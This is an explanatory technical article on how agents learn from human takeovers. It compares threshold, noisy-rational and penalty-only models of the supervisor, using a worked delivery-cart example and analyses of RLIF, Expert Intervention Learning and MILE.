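# What an agent learns from human takeovers under different assumptions about the supervisor

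## Why does learning from takeovers need a model of the supervisor?

Learning from takeovers means training a robot or a software agent on the moments when a person, called the supervisor, stops it or takes control of it. Many papers call these takeovers "interventions". The best-known supervisor is the safety driver in a self-driving test car. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Final Statement of Reasons* for its 2026 rules, this driver must watch the road, the car's steering and braking, and the responses of the driving software, and must be able to drive at once when safety requires it. A robot operator does similar work in a laboratory, keeping one hand on a controller while following the movements of a mechanical arm.

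Takeovers are attractive as training data because they take little extra effort to collect. Drivers would grab the wheel anyway, and each takeover leaves a record of a situation that the software handled badly, or seemed to. To improve the agent's behaviour using that record, the learner (the training algorithm) needs an assumption about why the driver took over, because the record does not contain the reason. This assumption is the takeover model, which describes how the chance of a takeover depends on the situation, the agent's action and the supervisor's values.

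### States, actions and values

Most work on the subject uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by acting and collecting rewards. At each time step the agent is in a state s, which describes everything in the present situation that affects what can happen next. The agent takes an action a, and the environment then moves to a new state and yields a reward, which is a single number. A policy describes how the agent behaves by giving the probability of each action in every state.

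The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible over the whole future, with later rewards counting for less. A discount γ between 0 and 1 sets how much less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1. The action value Q(s,a) is the discounted total that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows a given policy from then on:

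Q(s,a) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, starting from s with action a

Because Q includes later consequences, an action can have a low value without doing any immediate harm. For example, accelerating towards a sharp bend is fine for a second or so. The value gap measures how much worse the agent's action is than an alternative, usually the action the supervisor would have chosen. It equals Q of the alternative minus Q of the agent's action.

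In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward function. An agent that learns from takeovers has no such function, so it has to infer the supervisor's idea of good behaviour from the takeovers.

### What the log contains

*MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) records the state, the robot's action, the human's action if there was one, and the next state at every time step. A log from a large deployment looks much the same, except for the next state. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study with 96 robots, marks each frame to show whether the policy or a human operator supplied the action. The steps without a takeover also matter because, on most accounts, a supervisor who was watching and did not intervene has allowed the robot's action.

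A learner with enough entries can estimate the takeover probability φ(s,a), the chance that the supervisor takes over when the agent does a in s. If the supervisor took over on 3 of 10 such occasions, the estimate is 0.3. Most states in a realistic task occur once or never, so the learner has to generalise from similar ones. But even a perfect estimate of φ only describes the supervisor's behaviour. To infer Q, or anything else about what is good or dangerous, the learner also needs a rule that connects it to that behaviour.

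### Timing and content

A takeover carries information about when the supervisor steps in and how they correct the agent. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits the supervisor into a gating function, which gives the probability of stepping in at a given moment, and a human policy, which gives the actions that follow.

The timing of a takeover and the correction that follows can differ greatly in quality. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copied the correction would learn to brake hard at the last moment. It would learn a better lesson from the timing, which marks the approach to the collision as something to avoid. The method therefore trains on the timing of takeovers and does not need the corrections to be good.

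Other methods rely more on the supervisor's corrective actions than on the timing of the takeover. The survey *No Free Checker* (2026) describes HG-DAgger, an older and widely used technique that treats these actions as demonstrations for the policy to imitate. This requires corrections worth imitating, which operators do not always provide. The 96-robot study filters its corrections to reduce the influence of hesitation and abrupt movements around the switch to human control. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) uses both the corrective actions and the timing. In its example, a rally car skids towards the edge of the track until the driver takes over, recovers it and hands control back. The recovery is worth copying, and the agent can also learn from the timing that the middle of the track is a better place to be than the edge.

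In some takeovers, such as an emergency stop, the supervisor only presses a button to end the episode. From this the agent can learn that its behaviour should not continue, but not what it should have done instead. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) studies emergency stops because they isolate this problem.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) makes the difference between stops and corrections exact by specifying which options the human was choosing among. A person with an off switch can press it or do nothing. Pressing it leads to the robot's path up to that moment followed by standing still, and doing nothing leads to the path the robot was about to take. The press is therefore evidence only that the first path is better than the second. A person who pushes a robot arm aside chooses among all the pushes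 they could have made, so the correction compares one path with many. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) also gives stops and corrections separate formulas. As Jeon and colleagues point out, nobody observes the set of options. The learner has to guess it, and a wrong guess can make the inference wrong.

All this concerns takeovers that the human initiates. In the other common arrangement, the robot decides when to ask for help, so the timing reflects the robot's uncertainty more than the human's judgement of its behaviour.

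### One log, several explanations

Suppose a robot arm carrying a glass moves left, and the operator takes over. The log records the state, the move and the takeover, but not the operator's reason. Moving left may have been a mistake, and moving right would have been fine. The glass may already have been slipping, in which case the operator would have stepped in whatever the arm did next. Or the arm may have been doing the job correctly but slowly, and the operator was in a hurry.

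These explanations call for different training. If the action was bad, the policy should choose another one in that state. If the state was dangerous, the policy has to change several steps earlier, in how the arm grips the glass. If the operator was impatient, it might help for the arm to move faster, or there may be nothing to correct. More data only partly helps to tell these explanations apart. If the operator takes over equally often after left and right moves, the bad-action explanation looks weak, but the glass may still have been slipping or the operator may have been impatient.

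People do take over for reasons this varied. Nordhoff (2024), in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, interviewed 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance systems. They often mentioned taking over because they expected the system to fail (138 mentions). They also took over because a passenger was uncomfortable (28), because they enjoyed driving (17) or for reasons to do with the trip, for instance being in a hurry (14). The counts come from keyword matching and are weak evidence of how often each kind of takeover happens on the road, but they show that each kind occurs.

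People who supervise software agents also interrupt them for a range of reasons. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used an AI model to sort 500,000 interruptions of the company's coding agent by apparent reason. In 32% the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% the user wanted to do the next step personally, and in 5% the user had changed the requirements, so the agent's action could have been right when it began. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) reports that users sometimes stop a web agent before it has made any error, to prevent one they could not undo.

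The experimental protocol may even determine when the supervisor takes over. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) has the operator control the robot fully for the first three to five episodes to give training a stable start. A learner that treated those takeovers as objections to the robot's behavior would infer that everything the robot might have done was wrong.

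For years, California required companies to report each time a test car left autonomous mode. The California DMV dropped the requirement in 2026, saying that the reports, which included precautionary and routine takeovers, gave no meaningful insight into safety. The new requirement covers takeovers in response to a system failure that keeps the software from driving reliably, so the reports now indicate the reason for a takeover. A learner that has only the old kind of log must make assumptions about why the takeovers happened.

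### Three assumptions

The threshold model assumes that the supervisor takes over when the value gap exceeds a fixed amount δ, and otherwise leaves the agent alone. Above δ, the supervisor takes over either always or with a fixed high probability, no matter how large the gap is. A smaller δ describes a stricter supervisor. Some versions apply the threshold to something other than a single action. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026), the supervisor steps in once accumulated error passes a tolerance, which a single large error can do immediately.

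Under the noisy-rational model, the probability of a takeover rises smoothly with the value gap. The supervisor weighs this gap against c, the effort of reaching for the controls. A noise scale σ sets how sharply the probability climbs. With little noise, the supervisor takes over almost exactly when the gap exceeds c, and with a lot of noise, the probability stays close to one half. Large mistakes provoke takeovers more often than small ones, so the frequency of takeovers carries information about the size of a mistake. Korkmaz and Bıyık build their method on a model of this type.

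The learner can also avoid assuming anything about the supervisor's values. It gives the agent a takeover penalty, a reward of -1 when a takeover occurs and 0 otherwise, and trains it to minimize the total penalty. The agent learns to behave in ways that this supervisor does not interrupt, and the learner needs no assumption about why takeovers occur.

### Three possible results

Training may produce an estimate of the task reward, a function that scores how well the agent does the task. Estimating it is demanding because the function must rank behaviours that are all acceptable. A supervisor may allow both a smooth drive and a jerky one, but the task reward must still score the smooth one higher. An agent with such a function can improve on anything it did under supervision.

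A safety constraint specifies only which states or actions to avoid in any task, such as driving off the road or gripping a glass hard enough to break it. The agent must get its goals, such as where to drive or which glass to fetch, from another source. A safety constraint should still apply when the task changes, so a rule against being late for one particular delivery would not qualify.

The agent may instead learn the supervisor's tolerance, which is what that person lets pass, whether because of values, effort, attention or habit. Tolerance varies from person to person. Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent interrupted about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%. It attributes the difference to how they supervise: newcomers more often approve each action in advance and so have less to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something needs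 redirecting. An agent that learned from interruptions alone might conclude that newcomers were easier to please.

The three assumptions do not correspond one-to-one with the three results. For example, an agent can learn something close to a task reward from a threshold supervisor, or only a coarse boundary, depending on δ and on what the supervisor is judging.

### Where the assumption sits

In some methods the takeover model is part of the training objective, the quantity that the algorithm minimises. Korkmaz and Bıyık's algorithm uses the policy it is learning to predict when the human will take over, and adjusts the policy until the predictions fit the log. The predictions depend on the effort cost c, so changing c produces a different policy from the same log. Spencer and colleagues also put their assumption into the objective. They assume that the supervisor has a region of "good enough"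 behaviour and takes over as soon as the robot leaves it. The algorithm then learns a cost score that should stay below a fixed line for the steps the supervisor let pass and rise above it for the last stretch before a takeover. The researchers have to choose the length of that stretch.

Elsewhere, the assumption appears only in the proof that the training works. Luo and colleagues' algorithm gives a reward of -1 to the step before a takeover and 0 to all other steps, without using the threshold δ. They use δ only in a theorem that bounds how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best one.

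The effect of a wrong assumption about the supervisor therefore depends on where the method uses it. If the assumption is part of the training objective, an error in it distorts the learned policy. If only the proof uses it, training is unchanged but the guarantee no longer applies, and the training run may show no sign of this. Pronovost and colleagues object that methods based on avoiding takeovers rely on takeovers being informative enough to single out the desired behaviour, an assumption "neither stated nor satisfied in many practical settings". The charge that the assumption is unstated is a little unfair to Luo and colleagues, who set out a takeover model before their theorem and say that it may not fully represent real people. The more serious criticism is that real supervisors may not satisfy the assumption.

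Experiments in simulation can hide the problem, because someone has to program the supervisor. In Korkmaz and Bıyık's simulations, the supervisor took over according to the same model that the learner assumed, though they also ran a study with human subjects. Teegavarapu and colleagues compared common simulated supervisors with eight real ones and found that they behaved differently. The people tended to step in after the robot's progress had stalled for a while, and the value of the robot's action at a given moment poorly predicted when they would step in.

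### A delivery cart in a corridor

An invented example lets us compare the assumptions by hand. A delivery cart meets a person in a corridor lined with shelves. It can pass wide, pass close, stop and wait, or scrape a shelf. The state is the same at every meeting, and the supervisor would always choose to pass wide, so each move's value gap is the difference between its value and the value of passing wide.

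| The cart's move | Action value Q(s,a) | Value gap |
|---|---|---|
| Pass wide | 10 | 0 |
| Pass close | 9 | 1 |
| Stop and wait | 6 | 4 |
| Scrape a shelf | 0 | 10 |

Passing close lowers the value a little because it may startle the person. Waiting harms nobody, but it makes the delivery late, which lowers the value more. Only the scrape does damage. An ordering by danger would therefore differ from the ordering by value, with waiting as the safest option.

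In this example, the supervisor correctly foresees the cart's move, so the only unknown is why the supervisor steps in. Real supervisors often can't do this. Korkmaz and Bıyık point out that a robot operator usually has to decide before seeing the action, by guessing what the robot will do. The learner has a log of the corridor, the cart's move and whether the supervisor took over, but it doesn't see either column of numbers.

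## What is learned if the supervisor steps in at a fixed loss of value?

Luo and colleagues turn the threshold model into a formula for the takeover probability. Since people are not perfectly consistent, it includes a reliability β:

φ(s,a) = β if Q(s, supervisor's action) − Q(s,a) > δ

φ(s,a) = 1 − β otherwise

They suggest a β of about 0.95. The supervisor then misses one unacceptable action in twenty and interrupts one acceptable action in twenty.

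For the delivery cart, with β = 0.95, the rule predicts these takeovers:

| The cart's move | Value gap | Takeovers per 100 meetings, δ = 2 | Takeovers per 100 meetings, δ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass wide | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Pass close | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Stop and wait | 4 | 95 | 5 |
| Scrape a shelf | 10 | 95 | 95 |

With δ = 2, the worst acceptable move is passing close, which loses 1. With δ = 5, waiting is also acceptable, though it loses 4. A learner would soon see two groups of moves in either log, but it could not rank the moves within a group. At δ = 2, for instance, waiting and scraping look equally bad. The learner also could not determine the exact threshold or the moves' values. Any threshold from 1 to just under 4 would produce the same counts as δ = 2, and so would changing the value of a scrape from 0 to −1,000.

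This matters once the cart starts choosing its own moves. At δ = 5 it might wait at every meeting, and the supervisor would mostly let it, even though they would always have passed wide. A strict supervisor, with δ below 1, avoids this problem because only passing wide is acceptable. The cart can then learn from the log which move is best, but not how much better it is. In general, a larger threshold leaves more policies tied for best. Luo and colleagues prove this in an appendix, although their lemma is worded the wrong way round.

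### Training on a takeover penalty

RLIF, the algorithm of Luo and colleagues, trains only on the takeover penalty. In each round, the robot runs its current policy while the supervisor watches, and the algorithm applies the penalty to the step just before each takeover. The supervisor may keep control for a few steps before handing it back, and may take over several times in an episode.

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on a single dataset of every step, including those the supervisor controlled. The algorithm has to be "off-policy", meaning it can learn from actions that another policy chose. Luo and colleagues use an existing one, RLPD, without modification.

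The penalty falls on a single step, but it also affects the value of earlier steps, because an action's value includes later rewards. Suppose a loose grip leads, two steps later, to a movement that always provokes a takeover. With γ = 0.99, the movement has a value of -1, the step before it -0.99, and the loose grip about -0.98. If a firm grip leads to no takeover, its value is 0, and the policy learns to grip firmly.

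Pronovost and colleagues point out that avoiding takeovers can therefore rule out an action that never provokes one itself, if it leads to states where a takeover is unavoidable. The threshold rule contains no such states, because it compares actions within one state and the supervisor's own choice always has a gap of zero. Even an arm that is about to drop a glass still has an acceptable move. The rule can describe a supervisor who objects to a bad action, but not one who steps in because the situation is already dangerous. RLIF's training would handle both, since the penalty spreads back to earlier actions either way, but the theory covers only the first.

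The penalty is slightly older. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) also uses a value threshold and penalises the step before a takeover. It adds the penalty to an existing task reward, and its supervisor is a trained policy rather than a person.

They also explain why the threshold should apply to value and not to differences in behaviour. In their example, a car is stuck behind a slow vehicle, and the agent wants to overtake where the supervisor would stay behind. If the supervisor steps in whenever the agent acts differently, the agent never gets to overtake. Stepping in only at a loss of value lets the agent pass, and it can end up driving better than its supervisor.

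Penalising exactly one step makes learning depend heavily on the supervisor's timing. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had two operators watch 100 videos of robot failures five times each and mark when they would step in. More than half of the takeovers differed in timing by over 10 frames, or a third of a second. The robot in Luo and colleagues' experiments receives ten commands a second, so such errors could put the penalty three or more steps away from the right one. *Res-HIL* (2026) describes a variant that spreads the penalty over several steps before the takeover, with the largest share on the last step, and adds it to a reward for finishing the task.

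### How far the agent can fall short

Luo and colleagues prove a bound on the suboptimality gap, which is the difference in expected return (the discounted total of the rewards) between the best possible policy and the learned one. Their supervisor has two policies. The expert policy describes what the supervisor does at the controls. The reference policy is the one whose values the supervisor uses to judge the robot, and it may be much better than the expert policy. For example, a person can often see that a peg is going in crooked without being able to insert it well by hand.

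Writing V for the expected return of a policy and V* for the best possible return, the bound is:

V* − V(learned) ≤ min[V* − V(reference), V* − V(expert)] + δε/(1 − γ)

The first term is the shortfall of whichever of the supervisor's two policies is better. If the supervisor's judgement is perfect, it is zero.

The last term is the price of the supervisor's tolerance. The agent can lose up to δ on a step without provoking more than the occasional chance takeover. ε is the share of steps on which it acts differently from the supervisor, taking the larger of the shares for the two policies. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that count before discounting makes later ones negligible. For δ = 0.1, ε = 0.2 and γ = 0.99:

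0.1 × 0.2 / (1 − 0.99) = 2

Rewards in this analysis lie between 0 and 1, so the largest possible return is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If the better of the supervisor's policies earns 90, the agent earns at least 88.

The argument for the last term uses the policy difference lemma, a standard result also used in *How To Guide Your Learner* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023). Under this lemma, the difference in return between two policies is the sum of the value gaps at the states that one of them visits. The gap is zero when the agent and the supervisor choose the same action. In the example, they differ on about 20 of the 100 steps that count, and each difference lowers the value by at most 0.1.

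A loss of 2 in 100 is small, but it depends on ε, and nothing in RLIF's training keeps ε low. The takeover penalty gives the agent no reason to agree with the supervisor as long as its own choice is acceptable. If the agent disagrees with the supervisor at every step, the term rises to 10. If ε stays at 0.2 but δ is 5, the term is 100, so the bound guarantees nothing.

Liu and colleagues apply the same kind of threshold to imitation, where the agent copies the corrections. Their bound for an episode of H steps, written here with different letters, is pH + feH², where p is the threshold, f is the share of steps with the expert in control, and e is the agent's error rate in copying the corrections. With p = 0, the expert controls every step, so f = 1 and the method becomes plain imitation of demonstrations.

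A higher threshold allows more small mistakes, which raises the first term, but it leaves less for the agent to copy. With H = 100 and e = 0.01, plain imitation could lose 0.01 × 100² = 100, again the largest possible return. If a threshold of 0.1 cuts the expert's share of control to a tenth, the bound falls to 10 + 10 = 20.

Luo and colleagues' bound has no term for training error because it applies to a policy that maximises the takeover reward exactly. They separately analyse how much data is needed to get close to such a policy.

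### The supervisor in the proof

The bound also requires that the supervisor's own policy never trigger takeovers, apart from the chance ones that β allows. This always holds under the rule given at the start of this section, because the value gap between an action and itself is zero.

But the proof uses a different rule, in which the supervisor takes over if the agent's action is worse by more than δ than the reference policy's action *or* the expert policy's action. The gap to each policy is measured by that policy's own values.

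In the cart example, suppose the supervisor knows that passing wide is best but steers badly, and so would stop and wait if they took over. Let δ be 2. Under the original rule, the cart's move is compared with waiting, which is worth 6, so the supervisor steps in only to prevent the cart from scraping a shelf. Under the proof's rule, the move is also compared with passing wide, which is worth 10. Waiting is worth 4 less than that, which is more than δ, so the supervisor would have to interrupt their own driving, and the assumption forbids that.

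The theorem therefore covers only supervisors whose own actions come within δ of the actions they judge best. That seems to me a serious restriction, since it excludes many of the clumsy supervisors with good judgement for whom Luo and colleagues designed the method. It also means that taking the minimum in the bound makes little difference, because the supervisor's two policies can then differ in return by at most δ/(1 − γ), which is 10 in the example above.

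One step of the proof is also stronger than the takeover rule supports. It limits the difference between the agent's return and the supervisor's in both directions, which would mean that the agent could never do much better than the supervisor. The rule reacts only to losses, so it doesn't limit how much better the agent can do. The theorem's bound still holds because it needs only a limit on how much worse the agent can do, which follows from the policy difference lemma.

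The simulations also differ from the theory in using a relative threshold, which Luo and colleagues found worked well in practice. The simulated supervisor steps in when the agent's action is worth less than about 97% of the supervisor's own. For the cart, 97% of 10 is 9.7, so passing close would now provoke a takeover. In a situation worth 100, the same supervisor would accept a loss of 3. No single δ describes this behaviour, and the rule breaks down for negative values. If the supervisor's action is worth −10, the threshold is −9.7, so the supervisor would step in even if the agent chose the same action.

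### RLIF in a grid world and on a robot

Luo and colleagues used a small grid world to test what the agent learns when training works almost perfectly. The agent has to cross a 6×6 grid from one corner to the opposite one. The researchers drew a reward, hidden from the agent, between −0.1 and 0 for each square on the best route and between −1 and −0.1 for every other square, so a good policy has to follow the route precisely. In each round the agent received five trajectories with takeovers, and the researchers then computed the best policy for the takeover penalty exactly, so training error can't explain the result.

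The learned policy matched the best one along the route from start to goal. The learned values were high on the route and low elsewhere, but they did not match the true values. The threshold rule predicts this, because the learned values measure how many takeovers lie ahead, and how soon, so they reflect the hidden rewards only through the supervisor's decisions to step in. These values are enough for the agent to follow the route, but if something blocked it, the agent would have no sound basis for choosing between a detour over squares with a penalty of 0.1 each and one over squares with a penalty of 1 each.

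On standard simulated control tasks, the agent often did far better than its supervisor. In one task, a one-legged robot has to hop forward, and the reference expert scores 100. With a supervisor whose own policy scored about 15, RLIF reached 108, while HG-DAgger, which imitates the corrections, reached 25. On a task where a robotic hand turns a pen, with a supervisor that succeeded about 10% of the time, RLIF succeeded 64% of the time and HG-DAgger 29%.

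The bound does not explain these results, because such weak supervisors are unlikely to satisfy its assumption. The simulated supervisors used a separate, better value function to decide when to step in, so their timing carried information that their corrections lacked. RLIF did much worse when takeovers were random or based on a poor value function. The starting data may also have helped, because RLIF began the hopping and pen tasks with 50 trajectories from an expert dataset, all with zero penalty, which marks expert behaviour as acceptable. HG-DAgger trained on the same trajectories first, so they cannot explain the whole difference between the two methods.

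Luo and colleagues then replaced the simulated supervisor with a person, who watched a robot arm and took over by touching a 3D mouse. In one task, the arm had to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm, using only camera images. It started from five imperfect demonstrations and reached 100% success within six rounds, or 20 minutes including resets and computation. In the other, the arm had to hook a piece of cloth and pull it open, and it reached 95% success in seven rounds.

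Each success rate comes from 20 trials, so even a perfect score is compatible with a true rate as low as about 86%, at the 95% confidence level. The results show that a real person's takeovers can be enough to teach a difficult task quickly. They are weaker evidence for the threshold rule, because the researchers did not measure whether the operator followed it. A trial also counted as a success whether or not the peg went in smoothly, so the results do not show how the agent ranks acceptable ways of doing the job.

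### Turning takeovers into inequalities

Expert Intervention Learning, the method of Spencer and colleagues, reaches a similar division by another path. The agent picks the action with the lowest cost score C(s,a), and B is the line between acceptable and unacceptable scores. The log supplies three kinds of inequality:

- C(s,a) ≤ B for steps that the supervisor let pass
- C(s,a) > B for the last steps before a takeover
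- C(s,a) < C(s,a′) for every other action a′, when the supervisor is in control and does a

The training loss adds up the violations:

loss = Σ max(0, C − B) over the steps let pass
+ Σ max(0, B − C) over the steps before takeovers
+ λ Σ max(0, C(s,a) − C(s,a′)) over the supervisor's actions and their alternatives

The weight λ sets how much the corrections count compared with the timing. Spencer and colleagues use λ = 1 and B = 0. If the supervisor lets a step pass and its score is 0.4, that step adds 0.4 to the loss, and training pushes its score down. If its score is −0.1 or −5, it adds nothing. Likewise, a step just before a takeover adds nothing whether its score is 2 or 20.

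Once a score is on the correct side of the threshold B, the timing of takeovers no longer affects it. Differences in score between acceptable actions then come from the features that describe the actions, the starting parameters and the corrections. The corrections rank the supervisor's action above its alternatives in the states where the supervisor was driving. As written, the loss is also zero if every score equals B, so a learner needs a margin around B or some other way to exclude that solution.

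*Learning from Interventions*, the 2020 conference paper by Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues that introduced the method, presents this as a tradeoff. An agent must ask the supervisor everywhere to learn a policy that is optimal everywhere, but if the policy only has to be good enough, the agent needs just a level set of the value function, the boundary where the value crosses a fixed level.

Expert Intervention Learning stresses that its score is not a true action value. A true action value equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, so a learner that knows how the environment behaves can calculate the rewards from the values. The score does not obey this relation. RLIF's learned values do, but the only reward that can be calculated from them is the takeover penalty.

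Unlike RLIF's rule, the line B can put every action in a state on the wrong side. The method can therefore represent a state that is already dangerous and, without the third sum, can learn from emergency stops alone.

Dropping the first two sums instead gives HG-DAgger, and Spencer and colleagues construct a small example where it fails. An agent can turn left or right at the start. Turning left always leads to a state where the supervisor takes over and demonstrates a recovery. An agent that copies the recovery perfectly has no imitation error left, yet it may keep turning left and needing rescue, because the two sums that penalise the left turn are gone.

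The researchers tested the method on a one-tenth-scale model car that had to take a sharp right turn. The human supervisor tried to step in consistently to prevent collisions and jerky steering. Training ran for 24 rounds of up to 70 steps.

| Driver | Supervisor's steps until collision-free | All steps until collision-free | Jerkiness | Mean distance to obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert Intervention Learning | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.396 m |
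| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.437 m |
| Imitation of full demonstrations | more than 1,680 | more than 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.341 m |
| Human | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.675 m |

HG-DAgger stopped colliding sooner, but its final policy weaved from side to side because it copied the abrupt recoveries that made up most of its data. Its steering was about 90% jerkier than the human's, compared with 18% for Expert Intervention Learning, which also learned from the smooth stretches where the supervisor did not step in. Imitating full demonstrations gave the smoothest steering, but the car never learned to avoid collisions.

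In simulation, where the researchers could set the supervisor's threshold, an intermediate one worked best. A very strict supervisor kept the car from making mistakes it could have learned from, and a very lenient one rarely stepped in. The threshold also has to stay constant. In a racing game, the researchers used a neural network as the supervisor, and it gave very different scores to states that looked alike. Expert Intervention Learning improved quickly at first and then stopped improving.

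In the table, the human driver kept an average of 0.675 m from obstacles, while the car trained with Expert Intervention Learning kept 0.396 m. This suggests that stepping in at a threshold doesn't teach the car to leave as much room as the human does. The supervisor stepped in to prevent collisions and jerky steering, so driving smoothly past an obstacle at close range could count as good enough. HG-DAgger's car kept only slightly more distance than the Expert Intervention Learning car, so the car's limited set of features and movements may explain part of the gap with the human driver.

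## What is learned if the supervisor is assumed to be noisily rational?

A threshold supervisor responds to a late delivery and a scraped shelf in the same way, as long as both lose more than δ. A noisily rational one takes over more often for the scrape, and this formula gives the takeover probability:

φ(s,a) = F((value gap − c) / σ)

F(x) is the chance that a draw from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve centred on 0, falls below x. For example, F(−1) = 0.16, F(0) = 0.5 and F(1) = 0.84. Statisticians call a model of this form a probit model. It describes a supervisor who judges the value gap with a random error, typically of size σ, and takes over when the judged gap exceeds c, the effort of taking over.

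For the delivery cart, with c = 2 and σ = 2, the formula gives these rates:

| The cart's move | Value gap | (Gap − c) / σ | Takeover probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass wide | 0 | −1 | 0.16 |
| Pass close | 1 | −0.5 | 0.31 |
| Stop and wait | 4 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Scrape a shelf | 10 | 4 | 1.00 |

The threshold model produced only two different rates for these moves. The noisily rational model produces four, and the learner can convert them back into gaps. The rate for passing close, 0.31, corresponds to −0.5 on the curve, which gives a gap of 2 + 2 × (−0.5) = 1. The same calculation gives gaps of 0 for passing wide and 4 for waiting. The learner can therefore rank passing wide above passing close, as a task reward must, although the supervisor usually allows both. It cannot recover the gap for the scrape, because a log will show the exact rate of 0.99997 as 1.00, the same as for any very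 large gap.

This calculation requires c and σ, which Korkmaz and Bıyık set by hand for each task. Without them, the learner can still work out the third column of the table. Given that passing wide is the best move, it can also measure how far the other moves are from it. Passing close is 0.5 away and waiting is 2 away, so waiting loses four times as much as passing close. The absolute sizes remain unknown, because multiplying c, σ and all the values by ten would leave every rate unchanged.

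### Why some noise helps

As σ shrinks towards zero, the four rates approach 0, 0, 1 and 1, which gives the same two groups as a strict threshold of 2. The supervisor then judges every gap perfectly, so the agent can no longer infer from the log how large the gaps are.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, prove a general version of this with a small example. A person chooses between an action worth θ, a positive whole number, and an action worth nothing. A perfectly rational person always picks the first, so the choices reveal nothing about θ. A noisy person picks it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is 0.73 for θ = 1, 0.88 for θ = 2 and 0.95 for θ = 3. Each θ gives a different probability, so a learner that knows the probability exactly also knows θ.

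Too much noise is also a problem. With σ = 20, the cart's rates would be 0.46, 0.48, 0.54 and 0.66. These still differ, but after 100 meetings the estimated gap for passing close would typically be wrong by about 2.5, compared with about 0.26 when σ = 2. Chan and colleagues also simulated people in small random environments and found that a learner could infer the reward better from people with the right amount of noise than from perfectly rational ones.

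### Rates near 0 and 1

Suppose the cart scrapes a shelf 100 times and the supervisor takes over every time. The learner can conclude, with 95% confidence, that the gap is at least 5.8, but the data put no upper limit on it. To distinguish a gap of 10 from one of 1,000, the learner would have to see the supervisor fail to take over after a scrape, which would happen about once in 32,000 meetings if the gap were 10.

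*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) analyses the same problem for choices between two options. It gives each choice a weight for how much it contributes to the estimate of the person's preferences. In a typical case, the weight is 1 when the person is indifferent, 0.42 when the options differ by 1 and 0.07 when they differ by 2. Someone with a strong preference makes the same choice every time, so the choices cannot show whether the preference is strong or extremely strong.

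When taking over requires a lot of effort, takeovers can be too rare to reveal the differences between acceptable actions. If the controls were so awkward to reach that c = 8, passing wide and passing close would each lead to a takeover fewer than three times in 10,000 meetings, and the learner would need a very large log to rank them. The learner can estimate a gap from takeovers most accurately when the gap is close to c.

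One remedy is to record how long people take to decide, since they tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. The same paper combines response times with choices, and *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response times to learn how strong preferences are. Takeovers are harder to time because a supervisor who does nothing leaves no response time, and when a supervisor steps in, the log does not record when they first noticed the problem.

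### From value gaps to a policy

The cart example simplifies by assuming that the supervisor would always pass wide and that they correctly predict the cart's move. Korkmaz and Bıyık's method, MILE, doesn't require either assumption.

It starts with the corrective action. If the supervisor took over in state s, they would choose action a with this probability:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)) / sum of exp(Q(s,a′)) over all actions a′

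A noisily rational supervisor makes a Boltzmann choice, in which better actions are more likely. The supervisor often confuses actions of similar value but rarely makes a large mistake. With the cart's values, the supervisor would pass wide 72% of the time, pass close 27%, wait about 1% and almost never scrape the shelf.

Next, the supervisor decides whether to take over at all. Since they cannot yet see the robot's action, they rely on a mental model, π̂, which gives the probability of each action that they expect from the robot. They compare the value of their own intended action with the average value of the robot's expected action:

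chance of a takeover, given intended action a = F((Q(s,a) − average Q of the expected action − c) / σ)

Suppose the supervisor intends to pass wide and thinks the cart is equally likely to pass close or wait. The expected value of the cart's action is then (9 + 6)/2 = 7.5, so the gap is 2.5. With c = 2 and σ = 2, the chance of a takeover is F(0.25) = 0.60. The chance would be the same even if the cart were about to pass wide. In this model, a takeover is evidence about what the supervisor expected the robot to do, which may differ from what it was going to do.

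The overall takeover probability is the average of this formula over the supervisor's possible intended actions. If the supervisor is sure the cart will pass close, the average is 0.26. The figure in the earlier table was 0.31 because it was for a supervisor who would never pass close themselves.

To get the probability of a takeover with a particular correction, Korkmaz and Bıyık multiply the overall takeover probability by π(a|s). This is a simplification, because in their model supervisors with a better action in mind are more likely to step in, so good corrections should be somewhat more common among takeovers than under π. If the supervisor expects the cart to wait, passing wide should make up 77% of corrections rather than 72%.

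So far, every formula depends on Q, which the learner doesn't have. But the Boltzmann formula provides a way around this. Taking the logarithm of π(a|s) gives Q(s,a) minus a term that is the same for every action in the state. The term cancels when one action is compared with another:

ln π(a|s) − ln π(a′|s) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′)

For the cart, ln 0.721 − ln 0.265 is about 1, which is the value gap between passing wide and passing close. Korkmaz and Bıyık therefore replace every value gap in the takeover formula with a difference of log-probabilities. They use the robot's own policy in place of the supervisor's, and a second neural network to represent the mental model. After training, they discard the second network and keep the policy.

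MILE therefore never outputs a reward function or action values, although under its assumptions one could calculate the differences between action values from the policy. *MEReQ* (2024) also assumes a Boltzmann-rational person, but it infers a reward by fitting the reward's weights to the periods when the human is in control.

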